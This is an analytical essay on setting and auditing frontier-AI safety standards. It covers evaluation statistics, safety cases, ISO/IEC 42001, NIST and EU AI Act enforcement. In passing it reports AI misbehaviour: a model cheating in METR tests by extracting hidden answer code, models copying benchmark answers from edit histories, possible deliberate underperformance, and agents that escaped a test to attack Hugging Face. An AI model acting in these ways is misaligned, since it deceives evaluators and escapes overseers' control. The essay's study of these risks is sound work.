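The non-profit METR (2026) estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes skilled humans. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it had a severe scoring problem because the model often cheated. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

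METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. Counting them as failures, as METR normally does, gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 40 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. If a standard required companies to hold back any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass under METR's usual rule and fail under the other two.

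Counting cheating as failure makes sense when the aim is to measure honest software work. It could be a mistake in a test of hacking ability, because a model that breaks into the testing software has shown some of the skill the test is meant to measure. A cyber standard could require testers to report these runs separately and have experts judge what the model did.

The software around a model, which testers call a *harness*, can matter as much as the scoring. It passes information to the model and carries out the actions the model chooses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results under two harnesses on a set of simple games that come without instructions. Astra's best score was 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9 percent with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning and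 condensed long conversations. Astra still scored 96.7 percent with the second harness when the testers set its reasoning effort to "none".

With a limit of 80 percent, the choice of harness would therefore decide whether Astra passed. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies on equal terms and the other to see what a model can do with features its developer designed. It now publishes both results, but readers can easily mix them up. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness.

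For a safety limit, the harness that gets the most out of the model seems better, since an attacker would use it too. But companies may not look very hard for it. OpenAI was puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on these games, so it investigated and found that two settings tripled the scores (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). A company has much less reason to investigate a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, because the low score lets it release the model. Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving prompts, tools and extra training until no known method would predictably give a large improvement. This is a good rule, although two testers might disagree about when they have reached that point.

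### The number of runs

Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. This range is a 95 percent *confidence interval*. At its lower end, 6.7 percent, the model would finish three or more of ten runs only 2.5 percent of the time, and at its upper end, 65.2 percent, it would finish three or fewer only 2.5 percent of the time. A newer version later finished 6 of 10, but this is weak evidence that it is more capable. Two equally capable versions with nine successes in twenty runs between them would differ by at least this much about 37 percent of the time.

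The drafters have to decide what a company must do when a test doesn't show whether a model's success rate is above or below the limit. Suppose the limit is 50 percent and the interval for Mythos Preview runs from 7 to 65 percent. A company that holds a model back only if the test shows that its rate is above the limit would release Mythos Preview. A more cautious company, which releases a model only if the test shows that its rate is below the limit, would hold it back. If the limit were 5 percent, both companies would hold it back, since the whole interval is above that.

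For dangerous abilities, the cautious rule makes more sense, but it takes many runs. If a model's true success rate is *p*, the chance that it fails all *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 5 percent, testers need enough runs that a model with a 5 percent rate would fail all of them at most 5 percent of the time. This means 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which takes 59 runs. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 percent takes 299 runs.

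| Runs without a success | True rate ruled out with 95 percent confidence | Chance that a model with a true rate of 0.5 percent has no success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | above 45 percent | 98 percent |
| 10 | above 26 percent | 95 percent |
| 59 | above 5 percent | 74 percent |
| 299 | above 1 percent | 22 percent |

The last column shows the drawback of strict tests. A model with a true rate of 0.5 percent is within both limits, but it would fail the 59-run test about a quarter of the time and the 299-run test more than three quarters of the time. Testers can reduce these false alarms by allowing one success and adding runs. With at most one success in 93 runs, they can still show that the rate is below 5 percent, and the same model passes 92 percent of the time. At 100 million tokens per run, the 93 runs could use 9.3 billion tokens.

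A limit of 5 percent may also be less strict than it looks. If an attacker can keep trying, and each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of success, 14 attempts give a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. With a 1 percent chance per attempt, it takes 69 attempts. The limit should therefore depend on how many times an attacker could try before a defender noticed.

These calculations account only for chance within one test. If testers run the same simulated network 299 times, they learn a lot about that network but much less about others. They would probably learn more by running each of thirty networks ten times.

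### The records and the consequences

An outside reviewer needs to know which version of the model the company tested, what tools and budget the model had, and what happened in every run. Goemans and colleagues want independent reviewers to see the transcripts of individual runs. Runs that the company abandoned or repeated are especially important. Suppose a company has ten versions of a model, each with a true success rate of exactly 5 percent, and gives each the 59-run test. The chance that at least one version has no successes is about 39 percent. If the company reports only that version, its result looks like strong evidence of safety.

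Companies may disagree about who should see these records. Publishing everything would let any expert check the result, but criminals could learn how to carry out an attack from a transcript of a successful one. A company could reasonably publish the scores and show the transcripts only to an auditor or a government agency. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse when their assumptions fail, so the records would also have to show any later change to the model.

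Last, the company needs to know what to do if the model fails. It could cancel the release, add safeguards and release the model to everyone, or offer it only to vetted security firms, which can use the same abilities to find and fix weaknesses. A company that expects defenders to benefit more than attackers will prefer a limited release. A developer of open models has fewer options.

If the company adds safeguards, it has to test the model again with them in place. Murray and colleagues criticise the usual approach, in which a dangerous test result triggers a set of safeguards, because nobody measures how much those safeguards reduce the risk.

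With one set of choices, the finished requirement might read:

> Before releasing a model publicly, the developer shall have it attack the reference network 93 times, using the listed hacking tools, the most effective harness known to the testers, and up to 100 million tokens per run. If the model completes the attack more than once, the developer may release it publicly only after adding safeguards and showing that the model completes the attack at most once in 93 new runs, with testers trying to bypass the safeguards. The developer shall give an independent reviewer the records of all runs, including abandoned ones. The developer shall repeat the test whenever it changes the model.

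An outsider with the records could check nearly all of this, though deciding which harness is "most effective" still takes some judgement. Mythos Preview would clearly fail. But the original principle doesn't determine that the limit should be 5 percent rather than 1 or 20.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

The 93-run requirement uses a capability threshold, since it limits what a model can do. A *risk threshold* limits the harm that people expect from the model. One way to express that harm is to multiply each harmful outcome's probability by its severity and add up the results.

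A risk threshold can help drafters choose a capability threshold. Suppose society will accept $50 million a year in expected damage from the data thieves in the earlier example. If 100 criminals each make 10 attempts a year and each success causes $1 million of damage, at most 5 percent of attempts can succeed. If the model lets each criminal make 50 attempts, the limit falls to 1 percent. This calculation assumes that the model succeeds as often against real networks as against the simulated one, which may be far from true.

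Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds in principle because they concern harm directly. A model might be very good at hacking and still cause little damage if defenders are well prepared, but a capability threshold would not account for those defenses. Risk thresholds can also express different dangers in the same unit, which helps a company avoid spending heavily on a small cyber risk while neglecting a larger biological one. And a company that sets the acceptable level of risk before seeing the estimate will find it harder to decide afterward that a higher level is acceptable.

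Other industries already use risk thresholds. Under American aviation rules, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody could confirm this through flights alone, because showing it with 95 percent confidence would take about three billion flight-hours without such a failure. Engineers instead calculate the probability from the failure rates of individual parts, which they know from long experience. AI companies have no comparable data on the steps between a model and a disaster.

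Risk estimates are hard to audit. Suppose a company estimates that in one year its model has a 10 percent chance of causing $10 million in damage, a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion and a 0.01 percent chance of causing $100 billion. The expected damage is $1 million + $10 million + $10 million, or $21 million. The total rises to $111 million if the last probability is ten times higher and falls to $12 million if it is ten times lower. An auditor could hardly prove any of these figures wrong, and a company that wants to release its model has a reason to prefer the lowest.

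Murray and colleagues show how much guesswork is involved even with a careful method. They asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI on one kind of attack, let them discuss their disagreements, and then asked again. The estimates varied much more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than for the chances of success, and they also varied more as the AI tasks behind them got harder. The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions at this stage, but hopes they will help experts see where they disagree.

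People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of other industries in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. How regulators divide up a risk also matters. American rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers, including explosive debris and toxic gas, and now allow 100 in a million for all three together. An AI company could do the reverse and split one large risk into many small ones, each below the limit.

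Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. I think this is right for now. The risk estimate gives the drafters a reason for choosing 5 percent, and an auditor can still check the result by counting runs. Jackson and colleagues would give risk thresholds a larger role. They propose *Bayesian networks*, which link uncertain causes and effects and let analysts update the probabilities with new evidence.

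### Broad principles or specific rules

The drafters could also leave the principle broad and let a regulator judge each case. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches. Specific rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Broad principles adapt better to change, but they leave companies less sure of what they have to do and cost more to enforce.

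Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles and moving towards rules as knowledge improves, partly because the risks are poorly understood and developers are best placed to invent new safety practices. But they assume that developers' incentives conflict with the public interest, so they want regulators and outside experts to supervise closely how companies interpret the principles. Without this supervision, a company could interpret "serious help" in whatever way suits its next release. Broad principles are therefore a poor choice for an industry body with weak powers of enforcement.

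*Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), by the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt, explains why principles work better in medicine than in AI development. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient, have a long professional tradition and proven ways of applying their principles, and can lose their licence for misconduct. AI developers had none of these advantages to the same degree. Some of this has changed since 2019, especially the methods for testing models, but engineers still don't need a licence to train a model.

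The network attack shows how quickly a specific rule can go out of date. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI warned that simulated networks without defences would soon be too easy to tell the most capable models apart. If a law named The Last Ones as the test, every leading developer might soon fail it, and officials would learn little about which model was most dangerous. The law could instead state the principle and the consequence of failing, and leave the choice of test to a technical body that can replace it within weeks. This is sensible as long as the companies do not control that body. California's Senate Bill 53 leaves more to developers than this approach would, and *Trust but Verify* says the state still has to decide how detailed their frameworks should be.

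### The safety case as a third way

A safety case lets each company choose its own evidence, as long as it can defend that choice. British regulators introduced the method in the nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Developers in safety-critical industries are supposed to start the safety case early and keep it up to date until they retire the system.

Goemans and colleagues build a safety case by splitting a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them directly. They also list *defeaters*, which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence. Suppose a company wants to show that the public release of a weaker model than Mythos Preview would not create an unacceptable risk of data theft. A short version of its case might look like this:

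| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The company has tested the easiest attack that could cause serious harm. | Advice from a national cybersecurity agency | Some methods of attack are secret. |
| Failure on the simulated network predicts failure on real ones. | Scores of people with known skills on the same network | Volunteers may be less determined than criminals. |
| The model cannot complete the attack. | At most one success in 93 runs | The scoring software may contain errors. |
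| The testers brought out the model's full ability. | Records of the prompts, tools and extra training they tried | Attackers may have better training data, or the model may underperform on purpose. |
| The company would notice and stop new kinds of attack. | Monitoring and a plan for withdrawing the model | Harm could spread too fast, or managers could resist withdrawing a profitable product. |

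The 93 runs support only one of the five claims, and the conclusion depends on all five. If each claim independently has a 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 77 percent. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, but suggest that future safety cases could assign probabilities instead.

A safety case is more flexible than a fixed test. If a company finds a better way to measure hacking ability, it can use the new method without waiting for a revised standard. A reviewer can also see which assumption looks weakest and ask for more evidence for it.

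The same flexibility makes safety cases hard to compare. One company might argue that its model cannot help a beginner attack a power grid, and another that its model cannot help an expert break into a bank. Even if both arguments were sound, a reader would not know which model was more dangerous. A completed template might still not be enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches such an argument, but does not claim that a case built this way would be sufficient or sound, even for near-term systems.

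A shared standard could make the cases easier to compare by requiring every company to address the same attackers and run the same core tests. Companies could still add other evidence. Reviewers would still have to judge whether the whole argument is convincing, and competent reviewers could disagree.

Comparison gets even harder once models become more capable. The argument in the table depends on the model being unable to carry out the attack. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, so its developer could not make this argument for a similar network. The developer would instead have to argue that safeguards stop attackers from using the ability, or that the model reliably refuses to help them. One company might rely on checking its customers' identities and another on software that blocks suspicious requests. The number of successes in 93 runs without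 safeguards would then be little help in judging which company's product was safer.

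## Standards for how a company manages risk

The AI standards that developers can already adopt are mostly process standards, and they leave each company to decide how much risk to accept. None of them contains anything like the 93-run test. The main texts for frontier developers are ISO/IEC 42001, the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

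### What a company produces for ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It describes an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, roles, procedures and records an organisation uses to run its AI work. Both a hospital that uses AI to read scans and a company that trains frontier models can adopt it.

The company first chooses a scope, the set of products and activities that the system will cover. It then writes an AI policy, assesses its risks, decides what to do about each one, and considers how its AI could affect people and society. It also has to monitor the results, audit itself, have senior managers review the system, and correct whatever goes wrong, as iTeh Standards' *Information technology* summarises.

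An annex lists 38 *controls*, or safeguards, in nine areas such as data, suppliers and the life cycle of an AI system. The company selects the controls that apply to it and justifies any exclusions in a *Statement of Applicability*. For example, a company that buys no AI components from others could leave out the control on suppliers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, says that most controls apply to most organisations. One control requires the company to document how it tests its AI systems and by what criteria, but the company chooses both the tests and the criteria.

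### What the auditor examines

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. A company hires a certification body, which audits it in two stages. In the first, the auditor reads the documents to check that the system makes sense, which typically takes one or two days. In the second, the auditor interviews staff, watches how they work and collects evidence that they follow the procedures. The certificate lasts three years, with yearly check-ups, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. There is also a standard for certification bodies, ISO/IEC 42006, which covers how long an audit should take and when to suspend or withdraw a certificate, according to iTeh Standards.

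Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate in January 2025 and called it independent validation of its framework for handling risk. It lists the certificate among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API. Amazon's certificate, announced in late 2024, named four cloud services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers. Microsoft has one for its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. The certificates mostly name products that businesses buy. To find out whether an auditor also looked at training runs or internal use, a customer would have to read the scope stated on the certificate.

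A three-year certificate can also outlast several generations of models. Anthropic's certificate was more than a year old when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's simulated network attack. The yearly check-ups would assess whether Anthropic had followed its procedures for the new model. The model's new abilities would not invalidate the certificate.

### A certified company with a dangerous model

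Suppose a company sells a coding model to businesses and holds a certificate that covers that product. The company's written procedure requires the 93-run network test before every release and lets the head of product accept any remaining risk. A new model completes the attack in 12 runs, although the requirement in the previous section would allow only one. The head of product reads the report, notes that the company monitors its customers for suspicious activity, accepts the risk in writing and releases the model.

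At the next audit, the auditor finds the test result, the risk assessment, the signature and the monitoring plan, so the company passes. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum number of successful attacks, so releasing the model does not breach it. The auditor might doubt that monitoring is a serious answer to the risk, but she would have no limit to cite. A rival whose model never completes the attack could fail its audit because it kept no records of its tests.

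The verdict would change if the company's own procedure had ruled out releasing a model with more than one success. The company would then have broken its own rule, and the auditor should report this. ISO/IEC 42001 can therefore hold a company to a safety limit, but only to one the company chose. The company can also raise the limit before the next model, as long as it documents the change.

### Whether orderly management makes products safer

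Supporters of management standards reply that a company cannot be safe without orderly processes. This is hard to dispute, since a company that does not know which version of a model it tested could not meet the 93-run requirement either. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said in November 2026 that AI companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Better records and clearer responsibilities would help with that.

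Older management standards give some evidence on whether the processes also improve results. ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, works much like ISO/IEC 42001 and sets no limit on pollution. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major polluters. After accounting for earlier emissions and legal violations, they found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than the others. This is a better result than King and Lenox found for Responsible Care, perhaps because ISO 14001 requires outside auditors and the early Responsible Care programme did not.

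The evidence on ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, is more mixed. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (David Levine and Michael Toffel, 2010) compared Californian companies that adopted it with similar ones that did not. The adopters survived longer and grew faster. They were also more likely to report no injuries that qualified for compensation, but the researchers found no evidence that their injury costs changed.

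Companies chose whether to take part in both ISO 14001 and Responsible Care, so neither comparison is conclusive. The facilities in the ISO 14001 study also already had legal limits on their emissions and established ways to measure them. A management system may have helped them meet those limits. Frontier AI developers have no such limits for most dangerous abilities, so the same kind of system could do less for them.

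An audit of a company's processes can fail to detect a serious problem with its product, as happened with the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and sold them to hundreds of thousands of women. The German certification body TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system and made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, without inspecting the implants or the business records. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certification bodies had no general duty to inspect either, though they had to act if they saw signs of a problem. TÜV Rheinland therefore had no general duty to look for invoices that would have revealed the industrial silicone.

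### The NIST framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, groups a company's work on AI risk into four functions. The company *governs* by setting policies, assigning responsibility and building a culture in which staff raise concerns. It *maps* risks by working out what an AI system is for, who it could affect and what could go wrong. It then *measures* those risks with tests and other methods, and *manages* them by deciding which to reduce, which to accept and whether to proceed.

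For the coding model, a company would name the person who may approve a release (govern), identify data theft as a danger (map), run the network attack (measure) and decide what to do about the 12 successes (manage). The framework divides these functions into 72 more detailed outcomes. One is that the company has shown the system to be safe, with a remaining risk no higher than the company's *risk tolerance*. NIST deliberately lets each organisation set its own tolerance, so a company willing to accept 12 successes could still achieve this outcome.

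No company can get a certificate for following the framework. NIST wrote it as voluntary guidance, with no minimum set of required outcomes and no scheme for approving auditors. A company can only claim to be "aligned" with it, and a customer would struggle to disprove that claim. Voluntary guidance was a reasonable choice for a text meant to suit banks, schools and AI laboratories, and it quickly gave them a common vocabulary.

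Lawmakers have started to rely on standards for managing risk. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives companies a defence in some cases if they find a violation themselves and substantially comply with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework. No certificate of compliance exists, so a court may have to decide what substantial compliance means. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to explain how they take national and international standards into account.

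### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which are large-scale dangers to public health or security, for example. The Act describes these duties only briefly. In July 2025 a group of independent experts published a Code of Practice that fills in the details, and its chapter on safety and security is the most detailed shared text for frontier developers so far. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement yet of what the EU expects from these developers.

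Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, divide the chapter into ten commitments:

| Commitment | What the company does | Fixed numbers and deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework | Writes down how it assesses risks and what safeguards each level of risk requires | New assessment at least every 12 months |
| 2. Identifying risks | Looks for systemic risks and describes how each could occur | Four risks that every company has to cover |
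| 3. Analysing risks | Tests the model, estimates the risks and monitors the model after release | At least 20 business days suggested for most tests |
| 4. Accepting risks | Decides whether the risks are acceptable, and proceeds only if they are | At least one risk level that the model has not reached |
| 5. Safety | Adds safeguards such as filters, refusals or restricted access | None |
| 6. Security | Protects the model's parameters from theft | Encryption of at least 256-bit strength; access checks every six months |
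| 7. Model reports | Sends the EU's AI Office the test results and the reasons for release | Five random samples per test; updates every six months for the most capable models |
| 8. Responsibility | Assigns responsibility for risks and gives those people enough resources | Yearly notice to staff suggested on whistleblower protection |
| 9. Incidents | Tracks serious incidents and reports them | First report within 2 to 15 days |
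| 10. Records | Keeps documents and publishes summaries where necessary | Storage for at least 10 years |

The four risks that companies must assess are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company must also bring in outside evaluators unless its new model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or it searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. In the second case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

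Nearly all the fixed numbers concern deadlines, records and security. None limits what a released model may be able to do. Commitment 4 comes closest to such a limit, because it forbids a company to develop, release or use a model unless the company has found its risks acceptable. This goes well beyond ISO/IEC 42001, but each company defines its own risk levels, which only have to be measurable and appropriate. One company might stop when a model completes the network attack in half its runs, and another when it does so in 5 percent. A model that succeeds in 20 percent would then be acceptable to the first company but not to the second.

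The Code currently requires competing companies to answer the same questions about risk but lets them set different levels. Each company has to justify its levels to the AI Office, which could push a more lenient company towards a stricter limit.

### A measure that an auditor can check

Measure 9.3 sets deadlines for reporting incidents to the AI Office. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

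The attack on Hugging Face shows how an auditor could check this. According to its technical report, OpenAI discovered on 20 July 2026 that its agents were probably responsible, so its first report was due by 25 July if the five-day limit applied. Accounts differ on how the EU found out. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before the news became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post. An auditor could settle this in minutes by checking the date on the first report.

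Deciding when the deadline starts still takes some judgement. An engineer may suspect on Thursday that the company's model caused a breach, while the managers are only convinced on Monday. The Code partly deals with this by applying the deadline to reasonable suspicions too. An auditor could check compliance with Measure 9.3, because internal messages would usually show when the suspicion arose.

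### A measure that leaves room for dispute

Measure 5.1 requires "appropriate" safeguards, which must be "sufficiently robust" against people who try to get around them. The Code defines appropriate measures as suitable and necessary for their purpose, whether they follow best practice or go beyond it, but it does not define "sufficiently robust".

Measure 5.1 doesn't provide a way to settle disagreements between people who have the same evidence and make sensible arguments. Suppose testers try 1,000 times to get a model to help with a cyberattack, and 20 attempts succeed. One auditor considers this 2 percent success rate impressively low. Another points out that an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The company answers that it closes an account after three suspicious requests, which reduces the chance to about 6 percent. The second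 auditor asks what stops the attacker from opening another account.

The drafters had good reason to keep the wording vague, since a fixed list of safeguards would soon have become outdated. An auditor can at least check that safeguards exist, that the company tested them under attack and that it reported their limitations. The AI Office could make the measure easier to check by publishing the success rates it considers acceptable for particular dangers.

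### Who signed

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No major Chinese developer is on the list. In July 2025, Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act.

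Companies that signed the Code can use it to show that they meet their legal duties under the Act. Meta, which refused to sign, has the same duties and must show in some other way that it meets them. The Commission accepts the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but Samwald and colleagues note that following it is not conclusive proof. Because the Act covers everyone who sells in the EU, the Code comes closer to a common standard than any voluntary agreement among the companies.

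### What the Commission can do

The Act's duties for these developers took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The Commission, acting through its AI Office, can now demand documents, run its own tests on a model and order the developer to fix problems (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 7 percent that some articles mention applies to other violations, such as using AI for a banned purpose.

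For a company with €20 billion in yearly sales, the maximum fine is €600 million, or about 11 days of sales. If two more months of testing cost this company a fifth of its sales in that period, it would lose about €670 million in sales. Its lost profit would be smaller, but the fine might still not deter it from skipping the tests, even if the Commission were certain to find out. Exclusion from Europe would be much worse, costing the company €5 billion in sales a year if a quarter of its sales come from there.

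The Commission may hesitate to use such a strong penalty. When it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Companies that expect the Commission to back down will consider exclusion unlikely.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

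The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date seems more likely, since 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in dealings with the EU.

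Some of the requests concerned safety, security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. In October Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and said that several Chinese companies had also received requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about how many incidents there had been, which ones affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports, but that Brussels still lacked complete information and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that formal investigations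 were possible.

By early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined any developer or opened formal proceedings under these rules. In October, some news outlets described its requests for information as an investigation. Four months is not long for a regulator that has to collect evidence first, but Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years.

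Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover the incidents, because it applies only to models on the market and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market. A court may have to settle the dispute. The Code covers a model's whole life, including development before release, so its signatories have promised more than the Commission says it will enforce.

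In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several campaign groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament urged the EU to go beyond requests for information and use its other powers where necessary. They also warned that the most demanding duties depend on self-reported information, such as how much computing power developers used and how their models scored. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims. Without it, a developer could file complete reports on time but with wrong numbers.

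### The late European standards

The EU often writes broad safety goals into law and leaves the technical details to *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies draft at the Commission's request. A company that follows one gets a *presumption of conformity*, so authorities treat its product as legal unless they have evidence that it isn't. European helmet makers use one such standard, EN 1078, which limits peak acceleration to 250 g. European regulators can therefore rely on a numerical limit, much as American ones do.

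In May 2023, the Commission asked for AI standards for *high-risk systems*, a legal category that includes software for hiring staff, judging loan applications or running critical infrastructure. The two bodies in charge, CEN and CENELEC, were supposed to finish by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and in October 2025 they shortened their procedures, hoping to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026, about 20 months late.

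The drafters of the European standards could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), a paper from the European Commission's science service, explains that international standards on AI risk tend to focus on an organisation's goals, while the Act protects people's health, safety and rights. A hiring tool that rejects qualified women may pose a large risk to applicants but little risk to the company that sells it. The drafters also had to agree on how to measure properties such as accuracy and robustness for very different products.

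The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, it postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amending law gives the late standards as one reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

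One fair reason to wait is that, without standards, a small company would have to guess what the law requires or pay consultants to do so. But waiting leaves job applicants and borrowers without the law's protection for another 16 months, and it gives companies that dislike a law a reason to let the drafting drag on. Company employees and consultants made up more than half of the main drafting committee, according to a 2025 count by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying.

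Legal 500 points out that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear. This removes some of the incentive to delay. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, companies will have to comply without them, or the Commission can write its own technical specifications.

The postponement does not change the duties of frontier developers. The Act lets them rely on the Code of Practice until a harmonised standard for their models exists, and the Commission's 2023 request did not include one. If the Commission requested one now and the work took as long as the standards for high-risk systems, it would be ready in about 2030, after developers had probably replaced their models several times.

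## What passing a safety test shows, and what it leaves out

A new model can pass a clear, agreed test and still be dangerous, because flaws in the test can make the model look safer than it is. In a test of dangerous ability, such as a simulated network attack, a model passes if it fails to complete the tasks, so including a task that nobody could complete makes it look safer. In a test of behaviour, such as whether it refuses to help a criminal, a model passes by doing what the testers want, so scoring it too generously has the same effect.

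### Faults in the test

The best evidence on faulty tests comes from coding and mathematics, where many outsiders can check the tasks. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real software projects. The model reads a description of a fault and tries to repair the code without seeing the checks that will score it. Three engineers reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

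OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers re-examined each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model often failed. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). The tests often rejected correct fixes. One required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. If all 82 problems were impossible, no model could have scored above 84 percent without already knowing the answers. The best score was already 80.9 percent, so the apparent slowdown in progress was probably due in part to the test's limits.

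OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set with 731 public tasks, and later audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review led by AI agents found 200 broken tasks and one by engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. In a separate audit, the forum post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* classified 15 to 24 percent of the tasks as unsolvable.

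The best models scored 80.3 percent on SWE-Bench Pro. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some checks were so loose that an incomplete fix could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models also copied answers from the projects' edit histories, and that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test for this reason.

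Experts who write tests make mistakes as well. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a test run by the research institute Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final count was 42 percent of the original 350, with 135 problems corrected and 12 deleted, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

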